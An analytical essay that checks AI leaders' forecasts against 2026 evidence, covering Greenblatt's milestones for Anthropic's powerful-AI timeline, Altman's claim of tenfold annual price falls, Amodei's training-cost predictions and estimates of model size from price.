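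Waiting until July 2027 would produce little evidence, however. Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of 6 percent. If it doesn't arrive, his log score will beat that of a company that had said 50 percent by log₂(0.94/0.50), or 0.9 bits. If it does arrive, his score will be 3.1 bits worse. One failure at 50 percent can't discredit Anthropic's view of AI. The milestones have earlier dates and could add to the evidence.

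### Deriving the milestones

Anthropic had published almost no milestones of its own for 2026, so Greenblatt took the order and relative timing of milestones from the *AI 2027* scenario. He placed powerful AI halfway between two levels of ability in the scenario, a point it reaches in September 2027. He also judged that AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had put it in June 2025, 27 months before that point. If powerful AI was to finish training at the start of March 2027, only 17 months remained, so he compressed the scenario's 27 months of events to about 60 percent of their original length.

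In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers six months before it becomes powerful AI. Compressing the timeline shortens this gap to about three and a half months, which puts automated research engineering (writing and running the software for training models and for experiments) at roughly December 2026. Greenblatt filled in the earlier dates by assuming that progress would keep speeding up, and adjusted some by judgment.

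| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Usually completes tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months; does most of a junior engineer's job |
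| December 2026 | Not applicable | All or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not applicable | All or virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not applicable | Powerful AI |

A fivefold speed-up means that AI is worth as much to the company as making every research engineer think, type and talk five times as fast. It covers design work and meetings as well as coding, so it is a much stronger claim than saying that engineers merge five times as much code.

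The forecast task lengths double faster than METR's measured horizon, which has doubled about every four months since mid-2024. Going from 1.5 hours to an eight-hour day between October and March takes 2.4 doublings, or about one every two months. Going from a day to two weeks by June takes 3.3 doublings in three months, or more than one a month.

### What Greenblatt expected instead

Greenblatt expected engineers to be about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. He thought December 2026 would look much like the table's description of March 2026, so within a single year his forecast was about nine months of progress behind the table's.

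He argued mainly from METR's trend, which he extended to the end of 2026 to get a horizon of 16 hours at a 50 percent success rate and 3 hours at 80 percent. A system that finishes a two-day task half the time is far from able to replace the engineers. He also thought METR's tasks were easier than those inside an AI company, where the work is messier and harder to check, and guessed that the horizon there was about half as long.

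He also did not think powerful AI would quickly follow automated engineering, and thought the gap might be anything up to about four years. Models often take more than a year to go from beating decent professionals at something to beating all of them, and the last few missing skills can be the hardest to train.

People who expect faster progress can answer that the trend will bend upwards because AI will speed up AI research, companies will learn to use reinforcement learning at a larger scale, or long tasks will become easier once a system can do medium ones. Greenblatt's main reply was that each of these could happen, but it would have to happen very strongly within about a year for the forecast to hold. He had more sympathy for a less formal argument. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do software work on its own, and now it was fairly good at it, so another eighteen months might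 be enough to get it the rest of the way. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15 percent chance to engineers being more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

### Both paths against 2026

Greenblatt's extrapolation was too slow. In May 2026, METR's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview at both success rates roughly matched the values he had derived for the end of December 2026. Progress that he expected to take fourteen months took about six, a slip ratio of 0.4.

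The result looks even better for Anthropic when converted to tasks inside the company. If Greenblatt's guess about the conversion was right, 16 hours becomes 8, a working day, which is the milestone for March 2026. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview that month, so on task length alone the company would have been on the fast path.

It is much less likely that it stayed there. The June milestone, tasks of two weeks, corresponds to about 160 hours on METR's scale, and METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours. The best public measurement therefore became unreliable just where the two paths separate. But if the horizon had been 16 hours in March and kept doubling every four months, it would reach only about 76 hours in December, or 38 inside the company. Even 76 hours is less than half of the 160 that the path required in June.

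Evidence from the companies also suggests that capability is behind the derived path. OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with tasks that take a single working day. Its research intern, announced in September, handles tasks of up to a few days, whereas the milestone for that month was tasks of many months. Even Anthropic, in a conditional statement in June, put tasks that take weeks in 2027, at least six months later than the derived path does.

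The figures for engineers' speed are too inconsistent to show whether the forecast is on track. Amodei's early 2026 estimate of a 15 to 20 percent speedup is well below the 1.8 times needed in March. The median of 4 times in Anthropic's March survey would be ahead of the June milestone, but Anthropic considers it too high, and Greenblatt isn't measuring output.

Progress in 2026 was therefore faster than Greenblatt expected and, from about June, probably slower than Anthropic's forecast required. He had written in advance that, if this happened, he would move his own dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later. His revenue forecast also looks too low. He expected AI companies to have annualized revenue of around $100 billion by May 2027, and Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

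A forecast should also become less likely to come true as time passes without the event. Anyone who gave a 50 percent chance to powerful AI arriving by early 2027 must have thought it might well come sooner, and Greenblatt supposed that Anthropic gave at least 25 percent to its arriving before October 2026. It did not arrive by then, since people were still directing the research at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic's figure was 25 percent, ruling out those earlier dates left 25 points out of 75 for the period up to early 2027, so its 50 percent should have fallen to about 33 percent even if it had learned nothing else.

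### Faster engineers and faster progress

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress attributable to AI. This measures something different from the September milestone of engineers working five times as fast, so it does not by itself refute that milestone.

AI progress, the rate at which models get better, depends on engineers, but also on the researchers who decide which experiments to run, the chips that run them, and larger budgets for computing and data. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result. Greenblatt guessed that engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70 percent faster.

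His guess gives one point on a curve. If equal percentage increases in engineers' speed always bring equal percentage increases in progress, which is a simplifying assumption, then

speed-up of progress = (speed-up of engineers)^0.23

where 0.23 is the power that turns 10 into 1.7.

| Speed-up of engineers | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times (March milestone) | 1.14 times |
| 3 times (June) | 1.29 times |
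| 5 times (September) | 1.45 times |
| 10 times | 1.70 times |
| 20 times | 2.0 times |

On this curve, engineers would have to be twenty times as fast before progress doubled. If Amdahl's law is fitted to the same guess, faster engineering alone can never double progress, because the rest of the work limits the speedup to about 1.8 times.

Anthropic could therefore have met the September milestone and still have reported no doubling. The finding is stronger evidence against the end of the path. Greenblatt's reconstruction requires AI research to be going much faster by February 2027, with powerful AI a month later, and in September the company had not seen even a sustained doubling. However, the finding is Anthropic's assessment of itself, and the company admitted in its amended S-1 that it had been late to notice earlier accelerations.

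### Objections to the method

Greenblatt set the milestones, and Anthropic never agreed to them. He invited corrections to his reading of the forecast, but the company may have expected slower progress at first and faster progress later. If so, a missed milestone shows only that he misjudged the path Anthropic expected. This is a serious objection to treating June's milestone as a test of Anthropic's honesty or skill. It is weaker as a defence of the forecast, because each month without a large speed-up means that progress must be faster in the remaining months for the forecast to come true.

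Amodei came close to giving a milestone of his own in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he wrote that AI may be only one to two years from the point where one generation of models builds the next autonomously. That range runs from January 2027, close to Greenblatt's February, to January 2028. An outsider can check the reconstruction against it, though "may" again means that a missed date wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

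Progress can also jump. Greenblatt assumed a fairly smooth path, but he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would probably need a breakthrough in methods. He estimated that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happen about once every ten years, which gives about a 12 percent chance of one in the sixteen months from his post to March 2027. Some of those breakthroughs would still be too small or too late to produce powerful AI by then.

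His own numbers show how much this weakens the test. He wrote that if something like the June milestone came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6 percent to perhaps 15. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave the milestone a 10 percent chance. The chance of both the milestone and powerful AI by early 2027 is then 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 percent. The other 4.5 of his 6 percentage points cover cases where the milestone fails but powerful AI still arrives on time. Missing the milestone should therefore lower his estimate only to 5 percent (0.045/0.90).

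So a missed milestone is good evidence against steady progress to powerful AI by early 2027, but not against a sudden leap. But Amodei can't easily rely on a leap, because he bases his expectations on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power. In the January essay he described progress so far as a "smooth, unyielding increase". He does expect AI's own contribution to speed up progress, but the milestones measure that contribution.

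### Where Anthropic's date stands

In January, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be considerably further off. He saw a "decent chance" of the shorter timeline and a "very strong chance" that it would arrive within the next few years. Fortune (2026) left out this uncertainty when it reported that he had predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years, and it described this as perhaps his most explicit prediction yet.

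Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May policy paper on competition with China, describes 2028 as the year "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". The company associates such systems with the same country of geniuses. This wording allows at least a year more than the earlier forecast but is consistent with it, since systems that arrive in early 2027 will have arrived by 2028.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. This appears to be the newest statement that puts a time on powerful AI. His earliest date was about fourteen months away in October 2024 and about twelve months away in June 2026, so it has moved back almost as fast as time has passed, much like Musk's dates for AGI. But he has also become more confident, going from "could" to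 "likely", so the new forecast doesn't simply repeat the old one.

Anthropic does not seem to have withdrawn the 2025 forecast. The blog post with "we expect" was still on its website, unchanged, in late November 2026.

Amodei's call in September for developers to slow down also affects the test. One reason he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. He wanted more time "before models reach critical levels of capability", as quoted in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so he evidently thought models had not reached those levels yet. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps by Anthropic.

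If developers choose to slow down, powerful AI could arrive after July 2027 for that reason, and the missed date would be weaker evidence about Anthropic's foresight. The 2025 forecast made no allowance for a slowdown. Anthropic could add one now by publishing its current date and how much a given slowdown would delay it. If it waits until the deadline has passed, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the delay was deliberate.

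## Forecasts of falling prices and rising bills

Company leaders also forecast prices and costs, which should be easier to test than forecasts of capability because developers publish their prices. Two of these forecasts seem to conflict but could both be right, because they are about different costs. Sam Altman says that AI gets about ten times cheaper every year, and Dario Amodei has forecast that the cost of training a model would rise about tenfold a year.

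### Five meanings of cost

| Quantity | What it measures | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | The developer's list price | Customers |
| Price of a fixed level of capability | The least anyone must pay for a model that reaches a given score | Customers |
| Price per task | Price per token × tokens used ÷ success rate | Customers |
| Cost of serving | Chips, electricity and staff needed to produce the tokens | The developer |
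| Cost of the next frontier model | Computing, research and staff needed to build it | The developer and its investors |

The price per token and the price per finished task can move in opposite directions. Output costs $30 per million tokens with GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose, for illustration, that Sol writes 20,000 tokens per attempt at a job and succeeds 60 percent of the time, while Astra writes 12,000 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Leaving out input, each attempt costs 60 cents with either model. A finished job costs an average of $1.00 with Sol and 75 cents with Astra, a quarter less, even though Astra's price per token is two thirds higher.

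### Altman's tenfold claim

In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the cost to use a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months" (quoted in Willison, 9 February 2025). As evidence, he said the price per token had dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

The example doesn't match the rule. A 150-fold fall over the 17 months from March 2023 to August 2024 is about 34-fold a year (150^(12/17)), and a shorter period would make the annual rate even higher.

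The example doesn't match OpenAI's prices either. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a 2024 article from DeepLearning.AI.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Fall in input price since GPT-4 | Fall in output price since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | $30 | $60 | | |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | $5 | $15 | 6-fold | 4-fold |
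| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold | 100-fold |

Epoch AI combines the two prices by assuming three input tokens for every output token, which gives $37.50 for GPT-4, $7.50 for GPT-4o and $0.26 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4 therefore cost 5 times as much as GPT-4o and about 144 times as much as GPT-4o mini. With four input tokens for every output token, GPT-4 cost exactly 150 times as much as GPT-4o mini. Altman was almost certainly describing GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model than the one he named.

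That slip would be harmless if GPT-4o mini were at least as capable as GPT-4, since Altman's rule concerns a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI's data show that GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4 on hard mathematics problems and that users preferred its answers in blind comparisons. But it did not match GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. The cheapest model that did in mid-2024 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19. The price of matching GPT-4 on MMLU therefore fell 17-fold in 14 months, or about 11-fold a year, which is very close to Altman's rule.

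The same data allow a fairer check of the rule as of 9 February 2025, the day he published it. For each of four tests, the table shows the cheapest model in Epoch AI's data that had matched GPT-4's score by then.

| Test | Cheapest model to match GPT-4 | Price | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 | 208-fold | 16-fold |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 313-fold | 20-fold |
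| HumanEval (short programs) | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 | 375-fold | 22-fold |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | 536-fold | 27-fold |

So the tenfold rule, if anything, understated how fast the price of GPT-4-level capability fell, but it was about right for older levels. The venture capital firm a16z estimated in November 2024 that the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU had fallen 1,000-fold in three years, or tenfold a year. a16z invests in AI companies and admitted that its method was far from perfect, partly because developers can train a model on the test. But Epoch AI's prices for the same score give nearly the same rate.

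Altman has since made larger claims. In July 2025 he said that OpenAI looked "about to deliver on 'intelligence too cheap to meter'" (Fortune, 2025). The phrase comes from a 1954 speech about nuclear electricity, which never became that cheap. In 2026, according to gentic.news, he said that costs had fallen 1,000-fold in the 16 months between o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model in late 2024, and GPT-5.4 in early 2026. That would be about 180-fold a year. The report is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what he said, and its explanation of the savings includes guesses about GPT-5.4's design. The claim may be accurate for some very hard problem that o1 could solve only at enormous expense, but it can't be a general rate, because no measure of overall AI prices shows a fall close to that size.

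### Independent measures

Three research groups have used published data to measure how fast prices have fallen, and their estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year.

| Study | Period | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Late 2021 to early 2025 | The cheapest tokens from any model that reaches a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A complete run of a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
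| Epoch AI (2026) | Since 2023 | The cheapest way to complete tasks at a given level | 13-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | A typical listed token at a given level of capability | 1.7-fold |

For its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI took past models' scores on six benchmarks. For each score, it listed the successively cheaper models that matched that score and fitted a trend to their prices. In the median trend, prices fell 50-fold per year, or 200-fold when Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 on.

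In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of complete benchmark runs by multiplying old token prices, recovered from archived web pages, by the number of tokens each model used. They then estimated how fast that cost fell over time among models with equal scores, keeping only models that no earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

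Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asked how much the general price level of AI has changed after adjusting for quality, as a national statistics office would. By the simplest method, which follows each model's own price from month to month, prices fell only 7 percent a year, because developers seldom change a model's price after launch. But this method misses most of what buyers gain, since a new model usually costs about as much as the older ones it surpasses.

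Zhu therefore estimated a capability score for each model from 4,605 benchmark results, then used the models on sale to estimate how price depends on capability and how the price of a given capability changes from month to month. Statisticians have long used this method, called a hedonic index, for computers. The price of a given capability fell about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval, 10 to 59 percent), or 1.7-fold. This is hardly faster than Moore's law as Altman states it, a doubling every 18 months, or 1.6-fold a year.

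### Why the measures disagree

The estimates differ most according to whether they track the cheapest model or the typical one. Epoch AI and Gundlach's group track the cheapest, and a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model will see similar price falls. Zhu's main index weights every listing equally, including hundreds that few people use. For 56 models whose use in 2025 Zhu could observe, the index fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and about 22-fold with more weight on heavily used models. That sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that the 1.7-fold figure is too low for the models people use.

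How fast prices fall also depends on the level of capability. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on GPQA Diamond, the price of the highest band fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold. A new ability is usually expensive at first, and other developers quickly find cheaper ways to provide it. After a few years the price is so low that there is little left to save.

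Very steep annual rates often come from short periods. The steepest trend in Epoch AI's data, for the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, rests on four models whose price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. The observed fall was 63-fold. The annual rate of almost 900-fold comes from fitting a trend through the four prices and extending it to a full year. For GPT-4's much older score on the same test, Epoch AI reports a 40-fold fall per year.

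Fitting a trend can also exaggerate how far prices fell. For models that match GPT-4's score, the fitted line falls about 660-fold, from $53 to $0.08, while the actual price fell 313-fold, from $37.50 for GPT-4 itself to $0.12 for the cheapest matching model.

The rate of decline also depends on the period measured. About half of the fall in Zhu's index happened in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Scarcity may be one reason it stopped falling. An analysis from May 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, and sellers in that position have little need to cut prices.

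Finally, a price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model uses. Customers also pay for the tokens a model uses to reason, so a model that is cheaper per token can cost more to run. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason they found a slower fall in prices than Epoch AI did in 2025.

Zhu's own method is also sensitive to its measure of quality. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that developers might have trained on them. Leaving those six out barely changes the ranking of the models, but it reduces the estimated price fall from 40 to about 29 percent a year, and the interval then includes zero. The estimate changes more than the ranking because a quality-adjusted price depends on how much better one model is than another, which benchmarks measure badly.

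Altman's rule still holds in a narrower form. The lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen roughly tenfold each year, both before and after he wrote. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold. But a company that picked a model in January 2025 and kept using it would have saved almost nothing since.

### Price per task

Most customers care about what a finished piece of work costs, and the evidence on that is limited. Zhu tried three versions of an index of price per task, covering different months. Two rose, by about 36 and 120 percent a year, and the third fell by 38 percent a year. The margin of error on each was wide enough to include no change. The main problem is that Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. An August version of the paper reported a result for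 price per task, but Zhu withdrew it in November.

Epoch AI's 13-fold figure does concern completed tasks. According to Zhu, Epoch AI takes the cheapest route to each level of performance across all models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Only 14 of the 87 models on that route appear in Zhu's data on tasks, so Zhu's results don't contradict the 13-fold figure. As an example of how such savings arise, a separate Epoch AI article reports that one model needed 43 million tokens to reach a certain score on the FrontierMath benchmark, and a later model needed 5 million.

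Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, shows how to separate the two parts of a saving. Its list price was 20 percent lower than its predecessor's, but Anthropic claimed that it cost users 40 percent less to run. If both figures are right, the number of tokens per finished job must have changed by a factor of

0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

So a job took about 25 percent fewer tokens, which accounted for slightly more than half of the saving. The rest came from the lower price, which is the only part an index of list prices would have included.

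The 25 percent assumes that the new model succeeds as often as the old one. If its success rate rose from 60 to 72 percent, using only 10 percent fewer tokens per attempt would give the same saving, because users would pay for fewer failures. A customer's saving also depends on the work. Someone who has the model read long contracts and write short summaries pays mostly for input, which stays the same length with a new model. If input made up 80 percent of the bill and only the output shrank by a quarter, the saving would be 24 percent, most of it from the lower list price. Anthropic claims a 40 percent saving on average over work that it chose, so customers should measure the saving on their own jobs before budgeting for it.

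### Efficiency, competition and subsidy

A price can fall because the product costs less to make, because competition reduces the seller's profit, or because the seller accepts losses to gain customers. Only falling production costs can keep prices falling for many years. Wiblin estimated Anthropic's gross margin in May 2026 at more than 70 percent. A company that gave up a 70 percent margin entirely could cut its prices by a factor of 3.3 (1/0.30), and only once, while under Altman's rule, prices fall by a factor of ten every year.

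Outsiders can't observe what it costs to serve a model, but some of the factors that determine it are public. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and does roughly 200 times as much work. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year. Arithmetic speed alone may understate recent gains, because running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

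Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in prices came from competition by comparing open models with all models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the internal numbers that training produces, so anyone can run the model and sell access to it. Because many companies sell access to the same open model, none of them can charge much more than the cost of computing, and the price should follow that cost fairly closely. If prices fall faster across all models than across open ones, the difference probably comes from shrinking profits.

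On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open ones, a ratio of about 1.15, so competition accounted for little of the fall. On contest mathematics, the ratio was 11.7 to 4.7, or about 2.5. After removing the effects of competition and better chips, the latter about 1.4-fold a year, the paper attributes the remaining fall of roughly 3-fold a year to better algorithms. The error margins on these estimates overlap a great deal, so the data are also consistent with competition having no effect.

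Individual price cuts show the effect of competition more clearly. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek cut the price of a model by 46 percent within weeks of its release, and *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* attributed the general fall in prices to fierce competition. In November 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its top model by 20 percent, and OpenAI soon matched the new price. A company with a 70 percent margin could make that cut without any improvement in efficiency and keep a margin of 62.5 percent, since it would be spending 30 cents to earn 80 instead of a dollar.

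New competitors keep arriving. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food, had built a model that matched American releases from February and claimed to have done so using only Chinese chips. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, a listed rival's shares fell 40 percent in two days. Investors evidently thought that one good new model could take away much of a competitor's future profit.

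Subsidy is harder to detect. Gundlach and colleagues removed models listed at a price of zero, which they took to be promotional offers, but they could not tell a price somewhat below cost from one slightly above it. If Wiblin's disputed figures are roughly right, Anthropic's cost of serving fell from 62 cents to less than 30 cents per dollar of sales in the year to May 2026, which suggests that it was selling tokens well above what they cost to produce rather than subsidizing them. Its customers received only part of the benefit of its growing efficiency. The gap between price and cost also makes it risky to infer a model's size from its price.

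### Training runs of $1, $10 and $100 billion

In April 2024, Amodei told Ezra Klein on his *New York Times* podcast that current models had cost roughly $100 million to train, that those then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. That June, on the podcast of Norway's oil fund, he said he thought training runs costing $10 billion or $100 billion would happen in 2025, 2026 or maybe 2027.

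Together, these statements imply growth of about tenfold a year, much higher than the best current estimate. Epoch AI estimates, in figures updated in November 2026, that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. (Computing has grown faster than cost by a factor of 1.4 a year, which is about the rate at which chips give more computing for the same money.) The last column below applies 3.5-fold annual growth to Amodei's figure of $100 million in April 2024.

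| Cost of one run | Amodei's date | Date on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Late 2024 or early 2025 | Early 2026 |
| $10 billion | 2025 or 2026 | Late 2027 |
| $100 billion | Perhaps 2027 | Late 2029 |

At 3.5-fold a year, any given increase in cost takes 1.8 times as long as it would at tenfold. A slip ratio of 1.8 is better than most of Musk's and about as good as Amodei's on code. But this miss is hard to explain as salesmanship, because investors would welcome hearing that models will soon be more capable, but not that they will soon cost a hundred times as much to build. Amodei may have expected his industry to raise money faster than it did.

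No company has published the cost of a recent frontier training run, but the cost of data centres gives a rough upper limit. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If everything in it lasted five years, using it would cost about $8.5 billion a year. A training run that used the whole site for four months would cost nearly $3 billion, before any profit for the site's owner. The largest AI data centres are only now approaching a gigawatt. A run could cost more if the developer spread it over several sites or rented at a high price, but it would be surprising if any run had yet cost $10 billion.

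Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and that this spending has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic spent about $7 billion on all its computing in 2025, including serving its customers, so it can't have spent $10 billion on one model that year.

Amodei could reply that he meant a broader measure of cost. It might include failed experiments, researchers' salaries and the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, or it might be the price of the machines rather than the cost of using them for a few months. A gigawatt site costs $38 billion, so if "a $10 billion run" meant a run on $10 billion of equipment, the forecast came true on time. As with his forecast about code, he didn't say what he was counting, and how accurate he was depends heavily on what he meant.

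### OpenAI's computing budget

OpenAI's projection of its own spending on computing through 2030 has risen from about $600 billion to about $750 billion and then to about $856 billion, a total increase of 43 percent. The projection is mainly a plan, since OpenAI decides how much computing to order, but it is also a forecast that customers and investors will supply the money.

If the $856 billion covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it averages $171 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, which was more than half of its revenue.

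Even the largest of OpenAI's projections implies that its spending on computing will grow much more slowly than it has been. Epoch AI finds that this spending has been growing about threefold a year. If OpenAI spent, for illustration, $50 billion in 2026 and tripled its spending every year, the five-year total would be about $6 trillion. To reach the projected $856 billion, spending would have to grow by only about 65 percent a year. The projection is therefore far below the current trend, even if its size makes it seem incredible, and OpenAI doesn't plan on that trend continuing.

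The upward revisions are weak evidence about capability. OpenAI might have raised its projection because its research was going well, but also because customers were using more than it expected, chips had become more expensive, or a rival was buying more.

### How both trends hold at once

Ben Cottier of Epoch AI connects falling prices with rising bills in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Reasoning models do better the more a user spends on running them, so people who want the best possible result keep spending more. Meanwhile, the cost of matching any earlier result falls quickly.

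Gundlach and colleagues found in the same data that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The table below illustrates both trends with a tenfold fall and a fivefold rise, using an arbitrary starting price of $10.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job that first became possible in year 0 | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
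| A job that first became possible in year 1 | | $50 | $5 |
| A job that first became possible in year 2 | | | $250 |

Altman's rule describes a customer who does the same job every year and sees its price fall 100-fold in two years. For a customer who always wants the hardest job that AI can do, the price rises 25-fold in that time. OpenAI's researchers, many of whom were using hundreds of dollars of computing a day by August 2026, resemble this second customer.

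Some of the improvement in record scores may come from spending more on each run, and the share varies by benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of a run constant. On software repairs and competition mathematics, though, record scores rose only 12 to 14 percent faster than scores adjusted for cost. Redwood Research reached a similar conclusion about software. It estimated the longest task that a model could complete half the time while costing no more than a set fraction of a human's pay, and found that this length grew about as fast under a low limit as under a high one. A customer with a fixed budget would therefore have seen most of the progress in software.

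Epoch AI's article on FrontierMath gives a reason to expect the bills for the hardest work to keep growing. Reinforcement learning lets models do new tasks largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well, and harder tasks often need more steps however efficient the model is. A developer can make each step cheaper, but a job with a thousand steps will still cost more than one with ten.

Total spending also rises because lower prices lead to much more use, as Altman wrote in his rule. If an ability becomes ten times cheaper in a year and a company spends four times as much, as Anthropic has been doing, the company gets 40 times as much of that ability. With that price drop, spending would fall only if use grew less than tenfold, and there was no sign of that in the demand for tokens in the first half of 2026.

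## Estimating a model's size and training from price, speed and chips

OpenAI and its main rivals keep secret the size of their models and the amount of computing used to train them, but outsiders can estimate both. A larger model costs more to run and tends to answer more slowly, so price and speed give some indication of size. A longer training run needs more chips and electricity, so a company's data centres give some indication of how much computing went into training. The estimates would be most useful for judging how capable a model is, but they become less reliable with each step of inference from price or chips to capability.

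### Size from price

To produce a token, a model does about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. Many recent models divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called the active parameters, and the cost of producing the token depends mainly on how many there are.

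An open model of known size shows how well the method works. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the French company's newest large model 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion. (Some early reports said 49 billion.) The list price is $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. Suppose that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million tokens then cost:

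operations = 2 × 52 billion × 1 million ≈ 1.04 × 10¹⁷

chip time = 1.04 × 10¹⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 260 seconds

cost = (260 / 3,600) × $2 ≈ $0.14

The input price is almost five times this figure, and the output price is almost fifteen times. Output costs more because a model can process a whole document at once but has to generate tokens one at a time, and during generation the chips' arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data.

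Several things could explain the gap on input. The rule of two operations leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which becomes large for long texts. Chips also sit idle when few customers are using them. The company also has other expenses, such as staff and networking, and wants a profit. We can't tell from the price how much each one contributes. If Mistral's chips are busy half the time and long texts and other expenses add 50 percent, a million input tokens cost it 43 cents, and its margin is 38 percent. If the chips are busy 80 percent of the time and long texts and other expenses add 10 percent, the cost is 20 cents and the margin is 72 percent.

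The hardware is uncertain too. Mistral runs its models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which cost more to rent and do more work. Nvidia claims that Mistral Large 3, the previous model, performed ten times better on a Blackwell system than on the H200, an improved H100. The vendor's figure probably reflects favourable conditions, but even a threefold difference would greatly change the cost of a token for a model of the same size.

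An outsider can avoid some of these problems by comparing a model's price with the prices of models of known size. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) reports 41 billion active parameters for Large 3, which the company listed at $0.50 for input. In April 2026, heise online's *Mistral AI* put the Pro version of DeepSeek's V4 at $1.74.

| Model | Active parameters | Input price per million tokens | Price per billion active parameters |
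|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion | $0.50 | 1.2 cents |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | $0.70 | 1.3 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | $1.74 | 3.6 cents |

Someone who knew the size of Large 3 and the two Mistral prices would have estimated 57 billion active parameters for Large 4, 10 percent too many. The same calculation from Large 4 to DeepSeek's model gives 129 billion, 2.6 times the actual number. Comparisons seem to work much better within a company than between companies, though three models are a very small sample.

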